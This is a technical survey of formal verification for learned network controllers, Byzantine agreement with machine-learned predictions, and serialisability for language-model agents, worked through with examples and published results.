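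Splitting the range of x at 0.5 makes it possible to prove the rule. For x in [0, 0.5], h₂ is always 0, so y lies in [0, 0.5]. For x in [0.5, 1], h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y lies in [0, 1]. Neither interval contains a negative number, so the rule holds. With several inputs, the ranges form a box, and the number of smaller boxes to check grows quickly as more inputs are split. Halving the range of each of ten inputs produces 1,024 boxes.

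The alternative is to hand an exact description of the network to a solver. The solver needs a yes-or-no variable z for h₂, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it outputs zero:

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, h₂ ≤ 0.5z, h₂ ≤ x − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − z).

The solver then searches for an x that breaks the rule by making y < 0. If z = 0, the inequalities force h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is not negative. If z = 1, they force h₂ = x − 0.5, so y = 0.5. No x breaks the rule, so it holds. If the rule were y ≥ 0.1, the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 0.05.

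Each neuron that might be active or inactive doubles the number of cases a verifier may have to consider. A network with 48 such neurons has about 280 trillion combinations. Solvers can usually rule out most of them in large groups, but not always. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Deciding whether a set of BGP policies has a stable solution is also NP-complete.

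Graph neural networks, in which nodes combine messages from their neighbours, can be even harder to verify because one network has to work on graphs of any size. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved in 2023 that, for some networks that classify whole graphs, whether any graph produces a given output is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly in every case. They also showed that the problem becomes decidable if the network classifies single nodes and the number of neighbours has a fixed limit, which is closer to the situation of a router or robot choosing its own next move.

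### Proofs about repeated decisions

A congestion controller makes decisions continually, and a rule may apply to a series of them. To check such rules, whiRL, a verification tool from 2021, gives a solver several linked copies of the neural network, one per decision. Its first version looked for violations within a fixed number of steps from a starting state. This can find a bug, but it can't prove that an unlimited run has none.

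The second version, by Amir and colleagues, adds *k-induction*. If k consecutive decisions can never all be bad, whatever the starting state, then no run can stay bad for ever. The solver tries k = 1, then k = 2, and so on, until it proves the property, finds a real violation or runs out of time.

Amir and colleagues applied this to a version of Aurora with 30 inputs (three measurements from each of ten intervals) and 48 hidden neurons. Earlier work with whiRL had shown that Aurora may lower its rate even after ten intervals with no loss and almost minimal latency. Amir and colleagues proved the weaker property that Aurora eventually raises its rate if such conditions persist. They gave the solver two copies of the network, whose histories overlapped in all but one interval, and it proved within seconds that at least one copy must raise the rate. A second property, that Aurora eventually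 slows down under persistent heavy loss, needed five copies and about 4.5 hours.

Both proofs imply a deadline for Aurora to change its rate, which is stronger than a guarantee that it eventually will. Under excellent conditions, at least one of every two consecutive decisions raises the rate, and under heavy loss, at least one of every five lowers it. But a rise may be tiny, and the next decision may undo it. The tool can also compute a limit on how far Aurora cuts its rate in one step under excellent conditions, though not on the combined effect of many steps. Both proofs assume that the conditions persist. The published formulas keep the measurements within a range and do not model the link. On a real link, a sender that kept speeding up would eventually fill the queue and end the excellent conditions.

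The solver can also prove that a policy is defective. DeepRM is a learned scheduler that assigns waiting jobs to a computing cluster. Amir and colleagues proved that whenever its queue holds five identical jobs, it ranks starting job 2 above waiting, no matter how much of the cluster is in use, even when no processor or memory is free. Earlier checks had found individual examples of this mistake but had not shown whether they were rare exceptions.

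### Choosing between trained copies

In their 2023 work on generalization, Amir and colleagues used a solver to choose among separately trained copies of Aurora. They reasoned that networks can learn badly in many ways, so bad ones should disagree with each other, while good ones should mostly agree. For each pair, the solver finds the largest difference between their outputs on any input in a chosen range. The procedure removes the quarter of the networks that disagree most with the rest, and repeats.

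The researchers started with 16 copies of the controller that all scored well in training, where the sender's initial rate was at most 1.5 times the link's capacity. They then tested the copies with initial rates of up to eight times the capacity, on links with little buffer space, so that many packets were lost at first. Nine of the 16 failed, and the procedure had removed all nine. The copy it finally selected performed best of the 16 in simulation.

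The solver's exhaustive search mattered because a faster method that follows the network's gradients often missed the largest disagreements. With that method, the procedure in most cases kept networks that generalized poorly. Even with the solver, agreement is only a heuristic, because networks trained in the same simulator can share a mistake and so show no disagreement about it.

### Comparing two runs of one network

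*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil et al., 2026) describes earlier checks, including whiRL's, as tests of *point properties*, in which an engineer picks one input, fixes the right action for it, and checks whether small changes to the input can alter that action. The label doesn't quite fit whiRL, whose Aurora proofs covered ranges of latency, although its checks of the video controller Pensieve did go through a list of download times in steps of 0.1 seconds. A more basic difficulty with point properties is that nobody knows the right action for most inputs, which is why developers train a policy.

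Their tool, diffRL, avoids this by comparing the network with itself. Let π(x) be the action for input x, and let s be a small change to the input. A robustness rule requires

|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d, for every x in the chosen range and every allowed s.

A monotonicity rule limits how far a controller's action may move in the wrong direction when only one kind of measurement changes, and changes in one direction. For example, Pensieve should not pick a much lower video quality when the network becomes faster. Writing the rule doesn't require knowing the ideal action.

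diffRL gives the solver two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with x + s. If the controller chooses from a list of actions, diffRL asks a separate question about each forbidden pair. Pensieve has six quality levels. If a drop of three or more levels counts as a violation, the forbidden pairs are 4→1, 5→1, 5→2, 6→1, 6→2 and 6→3, which makes six questions. If none has a solution, the rule holds throughout the range. Each question goes to up to three solvers that work in different ways, with a limit of ten minutes, so the answer can be "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown".

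The most striking counterexample came from CMARS, which divides radio capacity between groups of mobile users. Its inputs are scaled from 0 to 1. In a lightly loaded network, changing them by at most 0.001 moved one group's allocation from 3 units to 29, out of 30. Measurement noise could easily be that large. Adding a layer to the neural network didn't reliably help, and one three-layer version broke the rules much more often than its two-layer counterpart.

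Pensieve was also checked repeatedly during training. Violations became less common overall, but some verification queries that had returned "safe" returned "unsafe" after more training. Like a test result, a proof about a neural network applies to one exact set of parameters, so every update requires a new proof.

A smaller network can be easier to verify and perform about as well. Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters. Their rewards followed nearly the same course, but the verifier returned about 45% fewer "unknown" answers for the smaller one. Developers who want a verifiable controller can therefore start by making it smaller. This will not make every learned policy verifiable, because robot path-finding networks such as MAPF-GPT are many times larger, and language models are larger still.

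### Aurora at 70% and 100%

Zangooei and colleagues tested a retrained version of Aurora that used only three intervals of history (nine inputs) and replaced the original neurons, which many solvers can't handle, with ReLU neurons. They checked three rules. The controller should not switch from speeding up to slowing down when more packets get through, or when latency falls, and a small change to the inputs should not switch it between speeding up and slowing down.

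This version of Aurora draws each rate change from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network outputs the distribution's mean. diffRL reports a violation only if the mean goes from 0.25 or above to −0.25 or below, or the reverse for the robustness rule. When that happens, the two draws point in opposite directions at least 48% of the time. But a "safe" result doesn't rule out reversals, because even with a mean of 0.25 the controller slows down in 31% of draws.

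With each input limited to 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three rules. With the full ranges, one solver found violations of all three rules, and the other two ran out of time.

The 70% result covers only about 4% of the full box, because nine inputs at 70% each make up 0.7⁹ of it. For Pensieve, the ranges were trimmed equally at both ends. If the same was done for Aurora, the proof probably omits a link with no loss and minimal latency, because those values lie at the ends of their ranges. It would then also omit the most severe congestion. The share of real traffic that falls inside the verified part may differ from 4%, but an operator would have to record real measurements to find out.

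The violations at 100% need a similar check, because the solver can combine any three intervals of measurements, including combinations that no real link would produce. Zangooei and colleagues suggest adding constraints to rule these out and running the solver again. The problem affects only counterexamples, because a proof that holds for every combination also holds for the realistic ones.

### Putting the verifier into training

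A verifier that reports only pass or fail gives developers little help when a controller fails. They can retrain the controller, but the new one may fail in the same way. Canopy, presented at the EuroSys conference in 2026, instead runs the verifier during training and rewards the controller for getting closer to a proof. The abstract calls this quantitative certification. The results below are for the version in the first preprint (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), which gives detailed figures and uses the system's original name, *C3*.

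Canopy is built on Orca, whose neural network outputs a number a between −1 and 1. Orca multiplies the window that CUBIC suggests by 2²ᵃ, so it can shrink the window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold. Yang and colleagues trained one controller on a *performance* rule with two parts:

- If the recent queuing delays were all in the top quarter of their range, do not enlarge the window.
- If they were all in the bottom quarter, do not shrink it.

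Another controller was trained on a *robustness* rule, under which an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the congestion window by more than 1%.

At each training step, the verifier applies interval propagation to the delay measurements and leaves the other inputs at their current values. Suppose this bounds the controller's output, a, between −0.2 and 0.1 when delays are high, and that both the previous window and CUBIC's suggestion are 100 packets. The new window then lies between about 76 and 115 packets, a change of −24 to +15. The rule allows only changes of zero or less, which make up about 62% of that interval, so the controller scores 0.62. An interval entirely within the rule scores 1, and one entirely outside it scores 0. The training reward is 75% Orca's usual reward and 25% this score.

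The score gives partial credit, which makes learning easier than rewarding only complete proofs. But it is only a rough measure of distance, because an interval scores zero whether it is just outside the permitted range or far outside it.

Yang and colleagues found that Orca's own training made compliance worse, with the verifier's score falling as the usual reward rose. Adding the score to the reward reversed this but slowed training to about a fifth of its former speed.

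### How much Canopy certifies

The researchers tested the trained controllers on 22 traces of changing bandwidth, 18 of them synthetic. At each decision, they divided the relevant delay range into 50 slices and checked whether the verifier could prove the performance rule for each slice. The table gives the average share of slices for which it could, across different kinds of trace and buffer.

| Part of the rule | Canopy preprint (%) | Orca (%) |
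|---|---|---|
| High delay: do not enlarge the window | 54–69 | 24–44 |
| Low delay: do not shrink the window | 67–75 | 14–43 |

All 50 slices passed at 50 to 66% of decisions when delays were high and at 62 to 71% when they were low. The controller trained on the robustness rule passed it completely at 44 to 70% of decisions, while Orca did so at fewer than 5%.

These percentages cover only slices of the delay range in situations that arose during the tests, with every other input held at its measured value, so the certified share of the whole input space could be quite different. A missing proof does not mean that the controller breaks the rule, because interval propagation gives loose bounds, as it did for the toy network. However, the controller had no complete proof for the relevant part of the rule at a third to a half of its decisions, depending on the conditions. Canopy raises the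 proportion of decisions with a guarantee, but it does not ensure that the controller always obeys the rule.

Training on the performance rule also reduced delays. The next table compares 95th-percentile queuing delays, which only the worst 5% of measurements exceed.

| Compared with | Small buffers | Large buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | 7–38% lower | 29–78% lower |
| CUBIC | 13–47% lower | 57–84% lower |

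With small buffers, Canopy also used more of the link than Orca, by 0.1% on the artificial recordings and 5% on the real ones. With large buffers and highly variable bandwidth, it used 7.5% less, because the rule makes it speed up only after the queue has drained. Giving the verifier's score more weight reduced delays further but also lowered link use. At a weight of 75%, delays fell by 42% and link use by about 10%.

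Training on the robustness rule made the controller less sensitive to errors in the measured delay. With random errors of up to 5%, Orca's link use fell by as much as 18%, while the link use of the controller trained on the rule fell by at most 2%. Later adversarial tests by Chen and colleagues support this, as Canopy lost less of its link use than Orca in both experiments.

### Many decisions and several controllers

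Zangooei and colleagues point out that a network that always gives the same output satisfies their rules while doing nothing useful. Such a network would also satisfy Canopy's performance rule. Suppose two controllers share a 100 Mbit/s link, one sending at 10 Mbit/s and the other at 90, and neither ever changes its window. They never enlarge the window when delays are high or shrink it when delays are low, so a verifier could certify every decision they make. Yet one flow would always get nine times as much bandwidth as the other. The convergence proof for AIMD depends on how both rates change over many cycles, which rules about single decisions don't cover.

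Small permitted errors may also add up. Canopy's robustness rule lets a measurement error change the window by 1% at each decision. If 70 such changes were all increases and compounded, the window would double. Yang and colleagues reasonably argue that limiting the error at each step makes such build-up less likely, but they do not prove a limit on it. They note that their method does not support rules about sequences of actions, because those require a model of how the network responds, which generally needs strong assumptions.

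Verifying fairness would take at least two controllers, a model of the link, and enough decisions for the rates to settle. whiRL's five-step proof used copies of Aurora with 240 hidden neurons in total. A proof covering two such controllers over 100 decisions would need 9,600, not counting the link model. Researchers therefore measure fairness by experiment. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) notes that little is known about the fairness of learned controllers. In its tests with two flows, Sage shared the link well at most buffer sizes. Astraea, whose training rewards fairness directly, also shared it well at round-trip times from 10 to 140 milliseconds, the range it was trained on.

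Verification for robots now covers several learned controllers at once. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) works backwards from a collision, computing the sets of earlier states that could lead to it under the trained networks. If the robots' starting positions are outside all of these sets, they cannot collide within the number of steps covered. Predicting forward where a robot might go often fails to rule out a collision, because if the robot may pass an obstacle on either side, a single convex region that covers both routes also covers the obstacle. When the obstacle is a second robot, it moves according to another neural network, so the calculation uses the robots' positions relative to each other. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the robots move.

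A verified barrier function would give a stronger guarantee, because if its condition holds at each moment, the system stays safe indefinitely. But it also needs a model of how the system changes over time. Robots often have good motion models, but a congestion controller has no equivalent because the delay it measures depends on other people's traffic.

*Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) handles unknown traffic by having each node declare an upper limit on what it will send to the next. A checker at each node uses these limits to correct the controller's proposed action before the node carries it out. The paper proves that, in networks without cycles, limits on queue length hold at every node, provided that every checker finds an acceptable action, traffic stays within the declared limits and the hardware delivers the service that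 the checker assumes. The proof concerns only the corrected actions, so the controller can be a neural network of any size or a language model.

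## Designs that keep the proof and add a learned component

Some designers avoid the need to verify a trained network by giving the learned component a job in which no output can do harm. Their proofs have the form:

for every execution that the failure model allows, and every sequence of outputs from the learned component, the property holds.

The proof must hold even if an adversary chooses the learned component's outputs, so it remains valid whatever the component's size and however it is retrained. CS-PIBT has such a proof that robots will not collide, but not that they will reach their destinations. ReGuard uses rules to adjust a learned controller's output, but has no such proof.

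### Agreement with predictions

Many companies run software that flags machines behaving suspiciously on a network. In *Byzantine Agreement with Predictions*, Ben-David, Dzulfikar and colleagues (2025) asked whether servers could use such flags to agree faster. In their model, each of n processes receives n bits, one about each process, where 1 means "probably honest" and 0 means "probably faulty". B is the total number of wrong bits that the honest processes receive. The network is synchronous, at most t processes are Byzantine, and f are actually faulty in a given run.

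With perfect predictions, the honest processes could ignore the others and agree almost immediately. To cope with errors, each process first sends its prediction string to all the others, then classifies a process as honest if more than half of the n processes predicted that it was. A prediction-based protocol then chooses leaders mainly from those classified as honest. The full algorithm takes on the order of min(B/n + 1, f) rounds, and Ben-David and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

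The version without signatures achieves this speed only while B is at most about n^1.5. The version with signatures works for any B but sends more messages. Dufay and Dzulfikar removed the limit for the version without signatures and also reduced communication. Exchanging complete strings takes n³ bits, while their algorithm needs only slightly more than n² bits, up to constants. The processes form overlapping groups, and each group elects a leader using only a few bits from each voter. The leaders then reach agreement for everyone. A group is reliable if most of its members are honest and no process has misclassified any of them, and the pattern of overlaps ensures that most groups are reliable.

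### Why wrong predictions cannot break agreement

The fallback in Ben-David and colleagues' algorithm depends on *graded consensus*, a short protocol that gives each process a value and a grade of 0 or 1. If all honest processes start with the same value, they all get it back with grade 1. If any honest process receives v with grade 1, every other honest process also receives v, though perhaps with grade 0.

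Nobody knows B or f in advance, so the algorithm runs in phases that allow for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on misclassified processes. Each phase has five steps:

1. Run graded consensus.
2. Run an ordinary agreement protocol, which makes no use of predictions, for T rounds. Processes with grade 0 adopt its result.
3. Run graded consensus again.
4. Run the prediction-based protocol for T rounds. Processes with grade 0 adopt its result.
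5. Run graded consensus once more. A process with grade 1 decides on its value and stays for one more phase to help the others.

T doubles from one phase to the next.

Suppose an honest process decides v. It had grade 1 in step 5, so every honest process now holds v. In the next phase they all start with v and get grade 1 in steps 1 and 3, so none of them adopts a value from either protocol, whatever the predictions were. They all decide v at the end of that phase. Validity follows the same way when all honest processes start with the same value. Termination holds because T eventually becomes large enough for the ordinary protocol to finish.

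Agreement, validity and termination hold for every prediction, provided the network is synchronous and fewer than a third of the processes are faulty. Wrong predictions slow the algorithm by at most a constant factor.

### A hundred processes and 200 wrong bits

Suppose n = 100, t = 33, f = 30 and B = 200. A good protocol without predictions needs roughly f + 2 = 32 rounds. With predictions, B/n is 2 and the lower bound is three rounds, which leave room for a large saving, but the published algorithm without signatures needs far more than three rounds.

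Misclassifying an honest process takes at least 20 wrong bits about it, because the 30 faulty processes can vote against it and 20 more votes would leave it without a majority. 200 wrong bits can therefore misclassify up to ten processes if they are concentrated, but none if they are spread evenly, since each process is then the subject of only about two.

In the good case, the algorithm needs only its first phase. This phase gives 15 rounds to the prediction-based protocol, 15 to the ordinary protocol, and one to the vote, for a total of 31 rounds plus three runs of graded consensus. The algorithm is therefore slightly slower than the 32-round protocol, even when the errors are harmless.

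If ten processes are misclassified, the prediction-based protocol can fail, because its proof covers at most two at this size. The processes may then have to wait for a phase that gives the ordinary protocol 32 rounds. Both protocols get equal time, so such a run lasts at least 64 rounds.

The advantage of predictions appears in larger systems. With 10,000 processes, 3,000 faults and 20,000 wrong bits, B/n is still 2 and at most ten processes are misclassified. Five phases are enough and take roughly 1,000 rounds in total, compared with about 3,000 without predictions.

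Predictions do not reduce the worst-case number of messages. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm has a run in which all predictions are correct and the honest processes still send at least on the order of n + t² messages. They suggest that checking an agreement may take as many messages as reaching one.

### Using predictions to tolerate more faults or save messages

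Two later papers use predictions for other purposes, and in both, correctness depends on the quality of the predictions.

*Resilient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (Dallot, Melnyk and colleagues, 2026) aims to tolerate more faults by using predictions. All processes receive the same prediction, and the designer chooses α, the share of faulty processes to tolerate when the prediction is right. With 100 processes and no signatures, an ordinary protocol tolerates 33 faults without a prediction. With α = 0.8, the paper's algorithm tolerates 80 if the prediction is correct, but only nine if it can be arbitrarily wrong.

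The algorithm lets only a short list of processes vote, and the rest adopt the result. With 80 faults and a correct prediction, the list contains the 20 honest processes and at most nine faulty ones, just under a third of the list. If the prediction is wrong, all the faulty processes may be on the list, so the algorithm can tolerate at most nine faults in total. Dallot and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better combination of fault tolerance with correct and wrong predictions. A partly wrong prediction reduces fault tolerance less, because each additional error lowers the number of tolerable faults by at most one.

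Dallot and colleagues point out that when there are too many faults for the prediction-based algorithm, the processes cannot detect that it has failed. A fallback like Ben-David and colleagues' therefore cannot help here, because it relies on graded consensus to reveal that processes have not agreed yet, so that they can carry on with another protocol.

The trade-off is worse when predictions differ between processes. Any algorithm that tolerates faults in half the processes when these predictions are right can be made to fail by a single fault when they are wrong.

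*Decoupling Faults from Uncertainty* (Ben-David, 2026) avoids the lower bound on messages by assuming that every honest process has at most k wrong bits. Its algorithm works if n ≥ t + 4k + 1. In the example with 200 wrong bits, the 70 honest processes have just under three each on average. With k = 3, a system of 100 processes could tolerate 87 faults. Ignoring constants, a run with 30 faults would take about 600 messages, compared with nt = 3,300 for a classical protocol.

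But if one honest process has four wrong bits, the proof no longer applies, and the honest processes might disagree. Ben-David acknowledges that real monitoring software generally cannot guarantee a limit on wrong bits, because an attacker can behave honestly until the critical round. The paper presents the model as a way to study how much of the difficulty of agreement comes from not knowing who is faulty. An operator who used it with a trained detector would rely on the detector for safety.

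### Learning which protocol to run

Another approach is to let the learned component choose among proven protocols. *BFTBrain* (Wu, Loo and colleagues, 2024) tested six Byzantine agreement protocols under a range of conditions and found that none was always fastest. The table gives the throughput of four of the protocols with 13 servers, in requests per second.

| Condition | Zyzzyva | CheapBFT | HotStuff-2 | Prime |
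|---|---|---|---|---|
| All servers respond | 10,699 | 7,966 | 7,124 | 4,239 |
| Four servers are silent | 1,929 | 10,011 | 8,848 | 4,440 |
| Leader delays each proposal by 20 ms | 2,424 | 2,433 | 6,201 | 4,265 |
| Leader delays each proposal by 100 ms | 498 | 497 | 3,641 | 4,257 |

Zyzzyva is fast when every server replies, but it must wait for a time-out if even one does not. A malicious leader can slow several of the protocols by sending each proposal just before the other servers would replace the leader. HotStuff-2 changes leaders routinely, and Prime replaces a leader that is too slow.

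BFTBrain divides time into *epochs*, each lasting a fixed number of blocks of requests (about 1.3 seconds on average in the main test). During each epoch, every server measures quantities such as request size, the number of messages received and the time between proposals. A small model predicts each protocol's throughput from these measurements and chooses one for the next epoch. BFTBrain occasionally tries a protocol with lower predicted throughput, in case conditions have changed.

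A single server cannot be trusted to make this choice. Wu, Qin and colleagues had already outlined a solution in *Towards Truly Adaptive Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus*. Every server trains its own copy of the model, and the servers use a separate agreement protocol to settle on the training data. In BFTBrain, the servers agree on a set of 2f + 1 reports, where f is now the largest number of faulty servers allowed, and take the median of each measurement. At most f of the reports are false, so the median always lies between two honest values. All copies start from the same random seed and train on the same data, so they make the same choice.

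At the end of an epoch, the current protocol stops committing requests, and the next one starts from the history the servers have agreed on. Only one protocol runs at any point in that history, and it cannot change earlier entries. Wu and colleagues rely on an existing theorem that a system built this way is correct if each of its protocols is correct. The theorem holds for any order of protocols, so a badly trained model cannot cause a disagreement by making a poor choice.

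In Zyzzyva, a client can learn that its request has been committed before the servers do, so the servers might not know that the epoch is over. BFTBrain therefore ends each Zyzzyva epoch with a blank request that must take the protocol's slower path, which informs every server.

The combined system depends on the assumptions of every protocol it can choose. CheapBFT, for example, relies on trusted hardware to prevent a server from sending conflicting messages, and the tests only emulated that hardware's delay. The proof also depends on identical data producing identical models. If different software versions caused two honest servers to choose different protocols, the proof would not apply. The servers could avoid this by voting on which protocol to use.

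Wu and colleagues ran 13 servers for four hours, changing the conditions every 30 minutes. BFTBrain committed 18% more requests than the best fixed protocol and 119% more than the worst. It also beat a rule written by experts ("use Prime if the leader is slow, otherwise Zyzzyva") by 43%. When the maximum number of servers reported random measurements, throughput fell by only 0.5%.

In steady conditions, BFTBrain took between 0.8 and 5.4 minutes to find the best protocol. It then ran about 4% slower than that protocol on a local network and about 9% slower between two data centres. These delays and slowdowns are measurements, and there is no useful guarantee on how large they can get. According to the table, a model that always chose Zyzzyva while four servers were silent would lose four fifths of the available throughput, but the servers would still agree.

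### A checker between the controller and the network

Packet queues need a different design, because the learned controller may propose any action and not just one from a short menu. Bilal and colleagues call their checker, which corrects the controller's proposals, a certified operator. For each queue and each short time interval, it requires

packets removed ≥ current queue + largest possible arrivals − queue limit.

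Suppose a queue has a limit of 100 packets. If it holds at most 60 and up to 70 more may arrive, at least 30 must leave to guarantee that it stays within the limit. When the controller proposes an action that breaks a rule like this, the checker replaces it with the closest action that satisfies all the rules.

The checker needs a valid upper bound on the current queue length, but its measurements arrive late. Suppose the last measurement, taken three intervals ago, was 40 packets. If at most 70 packets arrived and at least 60 departed in each interval, the queue could now hold up to 40 + 210 − 180 = 70 packets. Longer delays can loosen this bound, and the checker then intervenes more often.

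The limit on arrivals is harder to guarantee. A customer contract can set it, and equipment can enforce it. If there is no contract, Bilal and colleagues suggest using a high percentile of recent traffic plus a safety margin. Without the margin, one interval in 100 would exceed a limit set at the 99th percentile, or ten per second if each interval lasts a millisecond. The guarantee then depends on a traffic forecast, but still not on the controller.

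The proof needs an additional condition when traffic can return to the same node, because each node's limit then depends on the others'. If a node receives 100 packets from outside and half of everything it sends comes back, it receives at most 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 packets in total. If everything came back, there would be no finite limit. The paper proves that consistent limits exist when the amplification around the loops is small enough.

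Sometimes no action satisfies all the rules. Suppose two queues must send 30 and 50 packets in an interval, the rules forbid dropping any, and the link can send only 60, which is 20 too few. The checker labels the interval "infeasible", records each queue's shortfall, and takes an action chosen to keep the shortfall small. Safety is not guaranteed for that interval. The checker also records when it lacks a bound it needs or when arrivals exceed their declared limit, so engineers can see which assumption failed.

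In simulations, the checker made little difference to reasonable controllers. With a controller designed to starve a queue, it reduced the longest delays and restored throughput. The calculation took about 37 microseconds for 128 queues and 335 microseconds for 512, about a third of a one-millisecond interval. The checker was not tested on real network hardware, where the scheduler may not deliver the service it requests.

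### Transactions under language-model agents

Databases have long had to handle programs that read and change the same data at the same time. Their standard guarantee is *serialisability*, which means the result is the same as if the programs had run one after another in some order. Several groups are now adding this guarantee to systems of language-model agents.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which two agents each did their jobs but together produced a bad result. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty software image. Agent B had to create a test copy of one of those services. A listed the services before the copy existed. B then read the faulty image and used it for the copy, and two seconds later A repaired the original. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty image.

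Neither serial order could produce this result. If A goes first, B copies a repaired service, and if B goes first, A finds the faulty copy and repairs it. Exclusive ownership of files or services would not have helped, because the agents never changed the same object; B used information that A was about to make obsolete.

Databases usually prevent this in one of two ways. Under *two-phase locking*, a program locks everything it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. Under *optimistic concurrency control*, a program runs without locks but must start again if something it read has changed. Both methods suit transactions that take milliseconds. Language-model agents can take minutes and often read far more than they need, so locks block many other agents and a restart discards a lot of work.

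CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order before they start. If an agent earlier in the order changes something that a later one has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. Every tool whose effects can be undone comes with a way to reverse them, so CoAgent can also undo changes made in the wrong order.

The fixed order prevents an endless exchange of notifications. Suppose x and y are both 8, one agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If both write 4 and then notify each other, both change their values to 2, then to 1, and so on. With a fixed order, only the second agent responds to notifications. The first sets x to 4, and the second sets y to 2 and stops.

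Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of conflicting tasks, ten times each. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locking was 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run. The optimistic method was slower than that baseline and used 83% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as the baseline and used 15% more tokens.

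CoAgent's proof assumes that a notified agent always judges correctly whether a change matters, but in five of the 100 runs an agent misjudged this. The proof also requires every tool to declare what it reads and writes, its *footprint*. Another language model writes these declarations for new tools, and the software cannot detect a conflict over an object they omit. CoAgent's serialisability therefore depends on learned components, whereas locking does not depend on any agent's judgement, provided that the locks cover everything the agents use.

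Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives machine-checked proofs for a more conventional approach. One anomaly it covers is *stale generation*, in which an agent acts on data that changed while it was writing its output. For example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds writing a booking request. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the old one. Khan proved that variants of locking and optimistic checking prevent this, and that a detector finds every such case in a recorded history. Khan also reproduced a real lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, and verified a fix.

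In Khan's tests, optimistic checking added about 8% to token use on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. Locking used up to 2.3 times as many tokens as running without protection. Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that conflict, so their results are compatible with the low overhead Khan found for optimistic checking. Khan's model assumes that an agent always produces the same output from the same input. Language models normally violate this assumption, and Khan acknowledges that the detector can miss cases when it doesn't hold.

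### Correct order and correct decisions

Serialisability does not make the agents' decisions correct. If the booking agent has the right date but chooses the wrong airport, the database will still record the wrong booking. Lyu and colleagues' proof explicitly assumes that each agent would succeed if it ran alone. In a separate test with no second worker to interfere, their agent failed 8 of 71 system-maintenance tasks.

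Serialisability also allows any serial order, even if people would prefer a particular one. Suppose a product costs $100, one agent raises the price by 10%, and another lowers it by $10. The final price is $100 if the increase comes first and $99 if the reduction does. If only one of these prices is acceptable, somebody has to specify the order or write a rule about the final price.

Methods that combine several agents' answers have a similar limit. The proof bounds how much malicious agents can change the result, but it doesn't guarantee that the honest agents are right. Suppose five honest agents estimate that a repair will take 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 days, and two malicious agents answer 900. The median is 6, and the malicious agents couldn't move it outside the honest range whatever they answered. But if the honest agents all rely on the same outdated manual and estimate about 50 days, the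 median will also be about 50.

Prose answers have no median, so the filter that Lee and colleagues tested relies on a language model's scores. A persuasive wrong answer can pass this filter.

### Filters that also block progress

A controller can satisfy many safety rules by doing nothing. Bilal and colleagues' checker counts a dropped packet as removed, so a controller could keep every queue within its limit by dropping all the traffic. An operator can prevent this by setting a minimum level of service for each kind of traffic, but every additional rule makes it more likely that no action satisfies them all. If two kinds of traffic are guaranteed 40 and 30 packets per interval, a link that slows to 60 cannot meet both guarantees.

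Transaction layers can block progress. Locks can cause deadlocks, which the software can break by restarting one of the agents, but the same conflict may happen again. Lyu and colleagues stopped a run and counted it as a failure once the same agent had been restarted five times. CoAgent avoids these deadlocks, but it holds back actions that cannot be undone, such as payments, until every earlier agent has finished. If one of those agents never finishes, the payment is never made. Khan's proofs about the deployed systems do not establish liveness.

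Agreement with predictions avoids this problem because the ordinary protocol runs in every phase, and its proof of termination doesn't involve the predictions. In the example with 100 processes, the algorithm was no faster because the ordinary protocol used half of the time even when the predictions were good. BFTBrain has no separate fallback because every protocol it can choose can make progress by itself.

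A transaction layer could copy the first of these designs by running the agents one at a time after a few failed attempts. No agent would then have to wait for a lock or be restarted because of a conflict. But the work would finish only if each agent eventually completed its task, and there is no proof that a language model will.

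## Learning a protocol and checking it before use

A learning program can also finish its search for a protocol before the system goes into service. A checker tests the result in every execution the failure model allows. The servers then run a fixed protocol, and no learned component makes decisions. A wrong guess during the search wastes computing time but never reaches the servers.

Hui and colleagues built a program called GGMS (Guided Global Monte Carlo Tree Search) that works this way. People specify which outcomes are correct, and GGMS searches for rules that always produce them, with no existing protocols to copy.

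### A protocol as a table

GGMS assumes synchronous rounds. In each round, every server broadcasts its current state, then looks up its next state in a table. All servers use the same table. In the consensus task, a server starts in state 0 or 1, its proposal, and ends in "decide 0" or "decide 1". In between it uses two internal states, a and b, which have no meaning until training gives them one. An entry might read:

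Round 1: (0, 0, lost) → a

For three servers and three rounds, Hui and colleagues count 54 possible inputs, each with two possible next states. That makes 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, different tables.

During training, a small neural network replaces the table and assigns a probability to each possible next state. The finished protocol always uses the most probable state. The network has so few possible inputs that a program can evaluate it on all of them, which is impossible for a policy that reads camera images or text.

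### A game against lost messages

GGMS treats the search as a game between two players. The adversary picks the proposals and decides which messages go missing, up to the permitted number of crashes. The protocol player picks the servers' next states. The protocol player scores +1 if the final decisions meet the specification and −1 if they don't.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, plays many versions of this game and spends most of its effort on promising moves. For the protocol player, it picks the move with the highest value of

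Q + cP√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average score so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves the search has rarely tried. The network then learns to predict the moves the search preferred.

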